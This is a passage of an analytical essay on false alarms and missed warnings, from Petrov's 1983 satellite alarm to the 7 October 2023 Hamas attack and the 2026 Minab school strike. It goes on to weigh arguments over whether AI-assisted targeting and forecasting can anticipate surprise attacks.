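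Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50–50. The sensible response was to keep checking, since those odds were far too low to justify a nuclear strike. By his account, protocol made him decide from the computer readouts alone, which left little room for further checks. The BBC presents retaliation as almost certain had he reported an attack, but Forden and colleagues say that the launch arrangements are unclear and that the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically. Petrov may have prevented a war, but nobody can say how close the Soviet leadership came to ordering a launch.

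The likely cause was sunlight. The satellites viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle so that missiles would stand out against dark space and reflections from the ground would be weak. Forden and colleagues infer that near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says this may have been the first such alignment since the system went into service. If so, the event that triggered the warning was both harmless and unprecedented for the system.

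The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms in both at once. Engineers also changed the software to filter out reflected sunlight. Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook, and he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too early.

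### When dismissal becomes a habit

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after many false ones. After the 1979 incident, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. His memo is one official's impression rather than a measurement.

Each false alarm does more harm as the number of them grows, because tired analysts miss more real threats. Suppose analysts recognise 90 per cent of the hostile aircraft among the 1,008 alerts, or about seven of the eight. The staff then lower the threshold, and the software finds nine hostile aircraft but raises 5,000 false alarms. If the analysts now hurry and recognise only half of the hostile aircraft, they catch four or five, which is fewer than before even though the software found more.

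A single tired or busy person can make the same mistake. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recounts that radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft about an hour before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The officer on duty assumed they were American B-17 bombers and told the operators to disregard them. His guess may have been reasonable, but he didn't radio the aircraft to confirm it. Even a small chance of an attack would have justified such an easy check.

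An enemy can also create false alarms deliberately. From the late 1960s Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts became used to seeing troops gather there. A week before it attacked in October 1973, Egypt called up reservists for what looked like another exercise, then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel had planned to call up its own reserves at least two days before a war, but began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

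A troop build-up is a strong warning if it almost always precedes an attack and rarely happens otherwise. Once it happens every year, it no longer changes the odds of an attack much, so the analysts were right to give it less weight. They needed signs that an exercise would not produce. Copple says they were watching for preparations by the Egyptian air force because they expected the war to open with air strikes, but Egypt had changed its plan.

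Even a well-founded dismissal can give an attacker an opportunity. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused NORAD's communications equipment to report random numbers of incoming missiles to different command posts. Staff recognised the error within minutes, partly because the numbers followed no sensible pattern. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same staff could have coped with a real attack that began while they were looking for the source of the bad data.

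### Learning from attacks that never happened

Missile warning has used software for decades. SIPRI (2024) describes systems that identify a missile's launch and trajectory by fixed rules, then pass the result to people to validate. A system trained on data might do better. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, reports the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and misses because it can process large amounts of data quickly. But the paper notes that there is little real data on nuclear war to train such a system on.

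A system could learn what a rocket launch looks like, because launches are common. Armed forces test missiles, space agencies launch satellites, and US warning satellites reportedly detected every Scud that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. But the system has no examples from which to learn whether a launch is the start of a nuclear attack, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another.

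Simulated attacks have the same weakness as synthetic images of launchers because they depend on their developers' assumptions, in this case about how a war begins. A system trained on them might give a five-missile strike a low score.

There is much more data on harmless events. By 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena since Petrov's alarm, and Forden and colleagues call these records an enviable database for designing warning systems. A model trained on such records could probably recognise sunlit clouds better than fixed rules can, but it would still have trouble with a kind of harmless event that nobody had recorded. The Norwegian rocket confused Russian radars partly because it differed from the rockets usually launched from the same site.

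The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours arms reduction, warns that an AI system could issue a false warning that appears accurate. Chatham House adds that neural networks are hard to explain, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Petrov could weigh the number of missiles and the age of the system, but an officer who receives only "attack, 97 per cent" has much less to question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI may overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and that leaders who don't recognise this may rely on AI too heavily in a crisis.

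Speed could make this worse. SIPRI (2025) warns that pressure to react faster may increase miscalculation and error. In 1995 the Russians reportedly tracked the Norwegian rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. If AI gives a warning earlier, leaders can use the extra minutes to check it, but they lose that benefit if they also decide earlier. There appear to be no public error rates for learned systems in this role, so most of the debate rests on reasoning about the missing data, not on tests.

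### When the numbers are guesses

The formulas need a base rate and two costs, and for an unprecedented threat all three are guesses. A long record of false alarms settles less than it seems to. None of the 147 possible threats that US officers discussed in 1979 and early 1980 was an attack. But if each such alert had a one in 200 chance of being real, there would still be a 48 per cent chance of seeing no attack in 147 alerts:

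0.995^147 ≈ 0.48

That calculation assumes that every alert has the same chance of being real, which is unlikely. The autumn of 1983 was far tenser than most, so an officer who used the average peacetime rate would have underestimated the danger. But sunlight reflecting off clouds can still cause a false alarm during a crisis, when people are most ready to believe it.

Staff who don't know the exact base rate can still use the formula to find the rate at which the decision would change. In the radar example, looking at an alert is worthwhile if more than about one track in 80,000 is hostile. Staff then only have to judge whether the true rate is above or below that. If they can't tell, a quick look is safer, provided the alerts don't overwhelm the people who check them.

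The harms are harder to settle because people disagree about which ones to count. Firing nuclear missiles doesn't stop the missiles already on their way. If the harm of missing a real attack includes only what retaliation could prevent, the threshold for retaliating should be extremely high. Supporters of rapid retaliation would reply that being able to fire before enemy missiles land discourages an attack in the first place. But firing that early leaves less time to discover a mistake. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command whom the National Security Archive cites, argued that US plans to launch under attack weakened the safeguard of first confirming that the attack was real.

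The 80 per cent detection rate is also a guess for a new threat, because it is based on known types of hostile aircraft. Suppose the software flags only 5 per cent of aircraft of an unfamiliar hostile type, and still flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. When it raises no alert, the odds that such an aircraft is present fall by only about 4 per cent, so staff would have little reason to take the lack of an alert as a sign of safety.

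## What do the Hamas attack of 2023 and the Minab school strike of 2026 show?

Israeli intelligence received several warning signs on the night before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Officers dismissed them because similar signs had come to nothing before. That reasoning is usually sound, but this time it led them to miss a real threat. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, US missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike was a false alarm, apparently caused by US records that still listed the site as military.

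The evidence is better for the Hamas attack, because the Israeli military has published findings about its own failure. The US military had published none about Minab by mid-October 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the causes of that strike comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased inquiry to reporters.

### The night before the attack

The Israeli military released its inquiry in February 2025, and Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* summarises the findings about the night before the attack. At least five warning signs reached Military Intelligence and Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gaza border. For example, dozens of SIM cards became active in Gaza, and Hamas moved its rockets in suspicious ways. Officers found a plausible explanation for each sign, mostly that the same thing had happened in earlier weeks,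 months or years. Another explanation was that Hamas was nervous, because leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before suggested that Israel was considering killing senior Hamas figures in Gaza.

The border was unusually quiet on Friday 6 October, after a summer in which Hamas had organised riots there on Fridays. The quiet was another reassuring sign. A duty intelligence officer told investigators there was nothing to write in the daily report, and some commanders took the chance to leave the area. An anomaly detector that counted rioters would have given that day a score well below zero, but staff who worry about riots naturally look only for high scores.

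Together, the signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert. After an overnight assessment, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, and the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, did not change the readiness of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division. Hamas killed 157 of them the next day. Southern Command had planned more aerial surveillance in response to the signs, but not until that day, and the attack began first.

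Intelligence officers also kept the signs from the troops on the border. Hamas watched Israeli movements, and a sudden change might have revealed that Israel had detected Hamas's secret activity. A false alarm could therefore have lost Israel a source of intelligence. The inquiry concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources.

### Adding up weak signs

Judging each sign separately can hide a danger that would be clear from all of them together. Suppose officers put the odds of a large attack that night at 1 to 10,000, and each of the five signs is three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the odds to 3 to 10,000, and an officer who has only that sign is right to dismiss it. Five signs multiply the odds by 3 five times:

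3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds are now 243 to 10,000, or a probability of about 2.4 per cent. An attack is still unlikely, but this probability is easily high enough to justify recalling commanders from leave.

Multiplying like this is correct only if the signs have separate causes on ordinary nights. Fear of assassination could have led Hamas to switch on phones and move rockets at the same time. In that case, the first sign provides most of the evidence and the other four add little. The officers' explanation was of a reasonable kind, because one harmless cause can produce several alarming signs. To test it, they would have needed to ask what Hamas would do before an attack but not when hiding its leaders.

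The inquiry found that some relevant staff saw only some of the signs. Air force officers had only partial information when they had to prepare two surveillance drones and raise the alert level of air-defence units, and nobody briefed the commander of the air force. The inquiry judged that a single authority aware of all the signs would probably have issued an alert. It made that judgement with hindsight, but the information was already divided among staff at the time.

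### Was technology to blame?

Critics have often blamed the 2023 Hamas attack on the army's faith in technology, especially the fence around Gaza, which had cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. The attackers broke through it in many places. Others blame commanders and politicians for believing that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

The inquiry offers some support for both views. Ynetnews reports that a habit of working remotely over encrypted systems had led intelligence centres to pass information along instead of analysing it. The large volume of information also blurred the line between the units that collected it and those that interpreted it. But the inquiry mainly attributes what happened that night to a rigid mindset. Officers relied on old assumptions and never made a structured assessment of what the signs meant.

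Another failure came from a decision about whom to watch. For years Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and deliberately did not actively monitor lower-ranking commanders or fighters. On Friday, the day before the attack, Hamas briefed dozens of operatives on the plan, then hundreds by evening and thousands of people in Gaza overnight. One captured attacker said he had time to phone his family to say goodbye and to call his commander about a rocket launcher he had forgotten. Military Intelligence had no location data for the attackers even while thousands of their phones and radios were operating inside Israel.

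The policy was a clear case of target-setting, and it is weaker evidence for the critics of technology than it may appear. It left the unit with too little surveillance of the people who carried out the attack, and better software could not have ranked calls that nobody collected. The officers who later described Lavender to +972 Magazine reported the same gap.

According to Ynetnews, the inquiry did not identify any algorithm that discarded a signal. People received the five signs and explained them away. Software may have filtered out other signals earlier without any officer noticing, but the published findings described here contain no evidence of this. They therefore do not support citing 7 October as a case of AI overlooking a threat.

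### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stands on land that once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside the same compound, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry.

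The school had a public website. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali, Reuters) used archived copies of the site to establish that the school stood next to the base.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note had no effect because the analyst entered it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, so the target record would change only if somebody read the note and typed in a correction. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

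Old records were a known problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, US target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, Congress's auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies in MIDB, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for the target were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the football pitch already existed. Old images would then be only part of the explanation, because an analyst could have seen the change by comparing them with older ones.

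The order in which staff updated their records also mattered. CNN reported in July 2026 that they started with mobile sites and those that posed a greater threat, and left fixed sites until later. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report, according to which much of the data for the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Starting with mobile sites is a sensible way to keep locations current, since a missile launcher can leave within the hour. But it uses movement as a proxy for how quickly a record becomes wrong, which fails when a building's purpose changes.

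Confidence in a label should therefore fall as the record ages. If a fixed share of buildings changes use each year, the chance that a label is still right is:

P(label still right) = (1 − yearly share that changes use)^years

Suppose one military building in 500 becomes civilian each year. After ten years, about 98 per cent of the labels on a list of 1,000 such buildings are still right, but about 20 of the buildings are no longer military.

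### What Maven did

Before the war, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and that it was among the targets recommended for the first day. No public account explains how the software ranked the site, but any method that multiplied high confidence in the label by a high value for naval facilities would have put it near the top.

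Officials said that such lists had taken hours to prepare in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. More than 1,000 possible targets needed approval within days, according to The New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. One team working around the clock for three days could have given each target just over four minutes. Several teams could have spent longer on each, but the number of teams isn't public.

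Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before an attack. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the Minab site's military label stayed high at every stage. If the reviewers all relied on the same database entry, their agreement was weak evidence that the label was correct. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which cuts had reduced from ten people to one, did not review the site.

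Maven did not create the false label, and no public account shows that it decided to attack the school. Nobody has reported that it warned that the record was out of date, either. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its product. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, and added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contracts specify. Central Command staff and Palantir could therefore each have believed that the other was checking the labels.

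CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about data that needed checking, but that commanders set them aside because they wanted to move quickly. Aydogan quotes one source as telling CNN, "It was obviously old info." According to Straight Arrow News, two of the sources said that the decision to set the alerts aside contributed directly to the strike on the school.

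It is hard to explain why staff were waiting for Maven to flag old data when these alerts existed. Perhaps the alerts appeared only on the platform where analysts prepare target records, and Maven users saw the finished records without them. Or commanders may have seen the alerts and waived them, while their staff assumed that someone had dealt with the problem. Engineers could fix missing alerts by connecting the systems, but that would not stop a commander from ignoring them.

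### What officials have established

The Pentagon has said little publicly about what caused the strike. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Unnamed officials had already told Stewart and Ali that US forces were probably responsible. Later that month two sources told Reuters (2026) that the people who prepared the target had apparently used outdated intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that Central Command officers created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

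It is also unclear how thorough the US review has been. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a CNN report, says that the military finished the first two phases of its damage assessment within a week, confirming US responsibility, but that the Pentagon never authorised the third, which was supposed to identify the causes. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. They may have been describing a different process, since a damage assessment and a command investigation are separate reviews.

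In mid-October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

The most detailed official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission's September 2026 report. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or from an attack on the base next door. The missiles therefore seem to have worked correctly. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US State Department said it gave the findings no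 credibility.

The UN mission describes the intelligence failure somewhat differently from Bloomberg's officials. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it. Unlike the building's label, which was wrong for years, such intelligence may be only hours old. Both could have contributed to the attack, for instance if planners believed a commander was visiting a building they already had on file. But if recent intelligence about a commander was the main reason for the attack, correcting the old database might not have prevented it.

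### The number of dead

No independent body has published a full count of the victims. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, from the public prosecutor in Minab: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and one teacher's unborn child.

| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Reported by |
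|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva | 150 students | Stewart and Ali |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156, including 120 students | DeCamp |
| Iranian state media | 168 people, most of them children | Gulf News |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers | Aydogan |
| Iranian authorities | at least 175 | Human Rights Watch |
| Bloomberg | more than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |

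The UN mission put the death toll from this strike and another in the town of Lamerd at at least 178, including 22 in Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's total, although the mission may have relied partly on Iranian figures.

Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that only sources connected to the Iranian government had confirmed the deaths, and asked why boys would have been in a girls' school. If the prosecutor's list of 73 boys and 47 girls is right, the many reports that describe a girls' school are incomplete. Human Rights Watch checked lists with dozens of names and matched some of the names to details on body bags and caskets. This supports the conclusion that many children died, but it doesn't establish the total number.

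### Did AI cause the error?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor less than three weeks after the attack, draws on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In this account, people had built the target list over decades from intelligence and satellite images. AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, so it had little to do with a fixed site already on file. Albergotti attributes the failure to the analysts who missed the changes or did not add them to the database.

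Later reporting supports that account of where the label came from, and even officials who criticised the use of AI agreed that the site had entered Maven with the wrong classification. The account is less convincing as a full explanation of the strike, because people still had to select the site and approve an attack. The officials Bloomberg cited said that reliance on AI contributed at that later stage, along with the deadline and the loss of civilian-harm staff. Albergotti's sources do not seem to have known about these expectations of Maven or the alerts that CNN described.

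Accounts also differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Anthropic's Claude was embedded in the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says such models have a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and cannot yet make targeting decisions. Neither connects Claude to the Minab record in particular.

Several of the reports that blame reliance on AI summarise the same Bloomberg investigation, so they are not independent of each other. The Los Angeles Times also reported on the 2019 note in June, but that story probably came from Bloomberg too, since the Defense Intelligence Agency gave its response to Bloomberg. CNN's sources separately described a tool that had detected the changes, although some of them may also have been Bloomberg's sources.

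There is therefore strong evidence that an old human error put the school on the list. It is plausible that AI helped the error survive, but this claim rests on unnamed officials, who have not said how many staff relied on Maven or what those staff would have checked without it. Publishing the report could change this.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, blamed the command more than the software. He said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, The Decoder reports. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he struggled to find people to do it. If so, the military was short of experienced reviewers well before the software began giving them longer lists.

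### Two observations that changed nothing

In both cases somebody recorded an unusual observation, but the existing assessment did not change. Israeli officers discussed the signs and found reasons to discount them, while the people who approved the Minab strike probably never saw the analyst's note. A better argument might have changed the Israeli officers' minds, but copying a sentence from one database to another might have been enough to correct the Minab assessment.

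The default outcome also mattered. Troops on the Gaza border stayed at ordinary readiness unless someone raised the alert, and the school stayed a target in the US system unless someone removed it. In each case, anyone with doubts had to overturn the existing decision and had little time left to do so.

In both cases, weak evidence favoured a fairly minor precaution. Israel could have recalled some commanders and raised readiness, and the United States could have left one fixed site, out of more than 1,000 targets, until the second day. The cases are therefore compatible, although 7 October can seem to show that commanders should act on weak evidence and Minab that they should wait for strong evidence. The mistake at Minab was to demand strong evidence for sparing the building when the attack required strong evidence.

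Precautions have drawbacks. If signs like those of 6 October appear every few weeks, an army that responds to all of them will tire its troops and may reveal its sources. The US planners wanted to disable Iran's navy before it could react, and a genuine naval facility might have been empty by the second day. These drawbacks seem small for a single night or building, but they add up quickly when staff must take the same precaution hundreds of times.

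Hindsight makes both errors look easier to avoid than they were. Investigators studied the five signs because an attack followed. Judging how well the signs predicted an attack would also require knowing how often a similar combination had appeared on earlier nights without an attack following. There is also no public count of the other targets in Iran whose records were equally old but still correct. The two cases illustrate how a warning can get lost, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

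### Would better AI have helped?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab, since software can compare far more images and documents than people can. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that targets will be checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, so that staff can look at any mismatch. The idea is promising in this case because the school had a website, an entry in Iranian business listings and a football pitch visible from space.

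Comparing satellite images would probably have revealed the fence, but also many harmless changes. On the list of 1,000 old military sites, 20 have become civilian. Suppose the software flags 18 of those, and also 300 of the 980 sites that are still military, because somebody has built a shed or moved a wall. Fewer than 6 per cent of its 318 alerts are sites that staff should remove. A commander who postponed every flagged site would lose nearly a third of the list, so an analyst has to check each one. At half an hour per site, that takes 159 hours, or about two days for ten analysts. This is possible even before a hurried war if ten analysts are free, but it would be much easier as routine work over the preceding years. Either way, the software would still miss two of the sites that have become civilian.

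Searching public records should cause fewer false alarms, because a shed wouldn't be listed as a school. But the Minab school stood beside a military base, and if a map placed the school's marker 100 metres away, the software could match it to the wrong building. Many places have no listing, and an enemy who knew about the check could register a barracks as a clinic. A person should therefore review any site that matches, instead of the software automatically removing it from the target list. The lack of a match should not count as evidence that a building is military.

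A language model could also have read the analyst's 2019 note if someone had given it access to the tool that stored the note. But with that access, a much simpler program could have shown the note beside the target record, so the missing connection mattered more here than the software's intelligence.

The alerts that CNN reported raise a more serious doubt. If commanders set aside warnings about old data to save time, they might also have set aside a warning from an AI. The wording could matter. A "needs review" message on hundreds of records gives a commander little information about any one of them. An alert that reads "this building appears to be a school", with a picture of the playground, is much harder to ignore. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for such inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.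 No published figures show how many it misses.

The argument that better AI would have helped is weaker for 7 October. Software with access to all five signs could have combined them, which no officer with partial information could do. But it would have learned what the signs meant from past records, in which SIM cards had become active and rockets had moved without an attack following. It might well therefore have reached the same conclusion as the officers.

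## Can AI anticipate an attack unlike earlier ones?

The Israeli officers who misjudged the signs in October 2023 already knew that Hamas was an enemy. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, calls this a situational surprise, in which the victim knew of the threat but thought an attack improbable at the time. In a fundamental surprise, nobody had considered the attack possible. Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, suggests 11 September 2001 as an example, because US agencies had not asked their intelligence collectors to look for hijacked airliners used as weapons.

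Bar partly blames the "streetlight effect" for fundamental surprises. An intelligence service asks for information about the threats it already knows, gets it, and becomes more confident that those threats are the ones that matter. Software trained on the information collected this way would start with the same gaps.

### The argument from missing data

The most direct sceptical case comes from Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, an article in the journal International Security, and from his shorter *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). Brenner, a researcher at MIT, once led US counterintelligence policy. His argument has roughly four premises:

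1. A system needs data about a coming attack, and often it has none. Some countries are hard to spy on, laws and secrecy rules keep records apart, and enemies plant false information.
2. The data it does have come from the past. Synthetic data imitate the past too, so the system will tend to treat what has never happened as something that won't happen.
3. A correct warning still has to persuade leaders, who may already have made up their minds.
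4. The future isn't fixed. The same situation can lead to several outcomes, and governments change their plans in response to each other.

He concludes that AI will improve short-term political forecasts and defensive planning but will not eliminate strategic surprise.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 illustrates the first two premises. The United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts relied on precedent and concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles on the island, since it had never done anything like that before. A system trained on Soviet behaviour up to that summer would probably have produced the same conclusion. A clear photograph would have been much more useful than a better algorithm.

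But the analysts in this example were people, and so were the officers who refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. People also learn from the past. The historical cases show that surprise is hard to prevent, not that AI would do worse than the analysts did. A stubborn leader can ignore a human adviser as easily as an AI, so the third premise is not about prediction. "Will not eliminate" is also a modest conclusion. An army deciding whether to buy a warning system wants to know whether the system would give earlier or more frequent warnings than its analysts manage alone, and Brenner's premises don't answer that.

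The fourth premise creates a difficulty that more data may not solve. Brenner points out that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, whereas governments react to each other's moves. Suppose a system warns of a raid, the army reinforces its border, and the enemy calls off the raid. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. If developers retrain the system on those records, it learns to give less weight to the signs that led to a correct warning.

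### The argument from cheap prediction

Goldfarb and Lindsay reach a similar conclusion through economics in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They set out the reasoning in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment and an action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, and judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth. For example, software can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of an umbrella (The National Interest, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*).

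Machine learning makes predictions cheaper. When one good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Cheap prediction therefore makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. How well AI does a task depends on whether it has both:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
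| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

In war, many tasks tend to involve poor data and difficult judgments, and an intelligent enemy makes both worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once software becomes good at solving a problem, the enemy will change the problem, or "go beyond the training set". The enemy can invent tactics that are hard to detect, pursue aims that nobody expected, or poison the data, and an attacker who wants surprise has good reason to do all three.

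This is a good argument against leaving strategic warning to a machine, but a weaker one against giving analysts a machine to work with, which Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves expect to be useful. Changing the problem can also hinder the enemy. If software reliably recognises convoys, an enemy can send its lorries one at a time by night, but then it moves more slowly and has more chances to make a mistake. Even a system that the enemy evades may therefore make the attack smaller or delay it.

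Their account also predates the spread of large language models, which can propose aims and criticise plans as well as fill in missing data. This makes prediction harder to separate from judgment, though someone still has to decide whether the aims a model proposes are the right ones.

### What the optimists propose

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) make a more hopeful case in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They reviewed three years of research, looked at commercial tools and interviewed officials, academics and people in industry. They did not test accuracy themselves, so their findings are informed opinion.

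Researchers found no system that could consistently predict where a crisis would break out. Existing models make narrower predictions. Some score countries for political instability, sometimes years ahead, though policymakers can already tell without software that Denmark will probably be calmer than Niger. Others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. Models that predict where something will happen usually forecast a week or less ahead and cover a small area, such as the Taiwan Strait.

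Balakrishnan and colleagues mention two successes but give no miss or false alarm rates for either. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the US military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Both cases also involved monitoring a known enemy in a known place, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can anticipate a fundamental surprise.

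The team accepts much of the sceptical argument. Major crises are rare, records of them are patchy, and some begin with one person's decision, as when a Tunisian fruit seller's self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. They therefore don't try to predict exactly when a crisis will begin. They compare the task to forecasting forest fires, where one can track dry wood and predict how flames would spread without knowing when someone will strike a match.

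They propose to build this capability in three phases. In the first, governments would collect and label records of tens of thousands of conflicts and crises; most existing collections have hundreds at best. In the second, analysts would compare the results of many separate models, which at this stage need only be thought-provoking, not accurate. The third would combine everything in a simulation that runs tens of thousands of times, partly on synthetic data. The first phase might cost $10 million to $60 million a year and the second $240 million to $460 million, by analogy with US estimates for new military space organisations.

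A larger collection of records would help only if small crises resemble large ones. There have not been tens of thousands of surprise attacks on the scale of Pearl Harbor, so most of the added records would have to be of riots, coups, border clashes and other smaller crises. One academic the team interviewed warned that current systems tend to treat a new war like the last one they trained on.

The team would check models by giving them only the information that analysts had before Pearl Harbor, 11 September or the Arab Spring. This is difficult with a language model because its training data includes accounts of all three. Unless its developers remove everything written afterwards from that data, the model may recognise the situation and recall the outcome. The team also proposes including conflicts that never broke out, which a fair check needs.

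### Neglected regions and far-fetched scenarios

Two of the proposals address attacks that nobody expects. One is to use AI to watch places that intelligence services mostly ignore. Suppose software checks 100 neglected regions every week, and one serious crisis a year begins in one of them. If 2 per cent of the checks raise a false alarm, there will be about 104 false alarms a year. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts would be real, but with only about two a week, an analyst could spend half a day on each.

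This would widen Bar's circle of light with fairly few resources. Bar similarly suggests watching economic and social trends, among other things. But this still requires data on the regions, and Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that the US and Britain may collect none in some places relevant to their security.

The other proposal is to have generative AI write scenarios that analysts would not think of. From 20 ways to carry a weapon, 20 kinds of weapon and 50 kinds of target, a simple program can easily list 20,000 combinations, including "small drones, from a lorry, against parked bombers". The difficulty is deciding which ones deserve attention. If the software ranks them by how often similar things have happened, it puts unprecedented attacks too far down the list for the analyst to reach them.

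Staff could also rank scenarios by how much harm they would do, or by how few resources it would take to rule them out. Bar describes an Israeli intelligence method in which analysts start with a hypothesis, even a far-fetched one, work out which signs would appear if it were coming true, and then watch for those signs. But each scenario added to the watchlist brings its own false alarms. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), which summarizes a 2021 workshop, warns that sensors dedicated to one rare event can increase both missed signals and false alarms.

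### The lorries outside the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine carried out an attack much like the one involving the lorry with the opening roof. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, cargo lorries parked at fuel stations and in lay-bys near Russian air bases. The roofs of wooden cabins on the lorries opened by remote control, and 117 small drones flew out. Pilots outside Russia steered them through Russian mobile phone networks. The drones took off so close to the aircraft at the bases that air-defence batteries had no time to react.

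Ukrainian officials claimed that about 41 aircraft were destroyed or damaged. A year later, CEPA's *One Year On Ukraine’s Airfield Blitz Still Echoes* reported at least 12 destroyed and three damaged, and noted that the true numbers may be higher. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a strike on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

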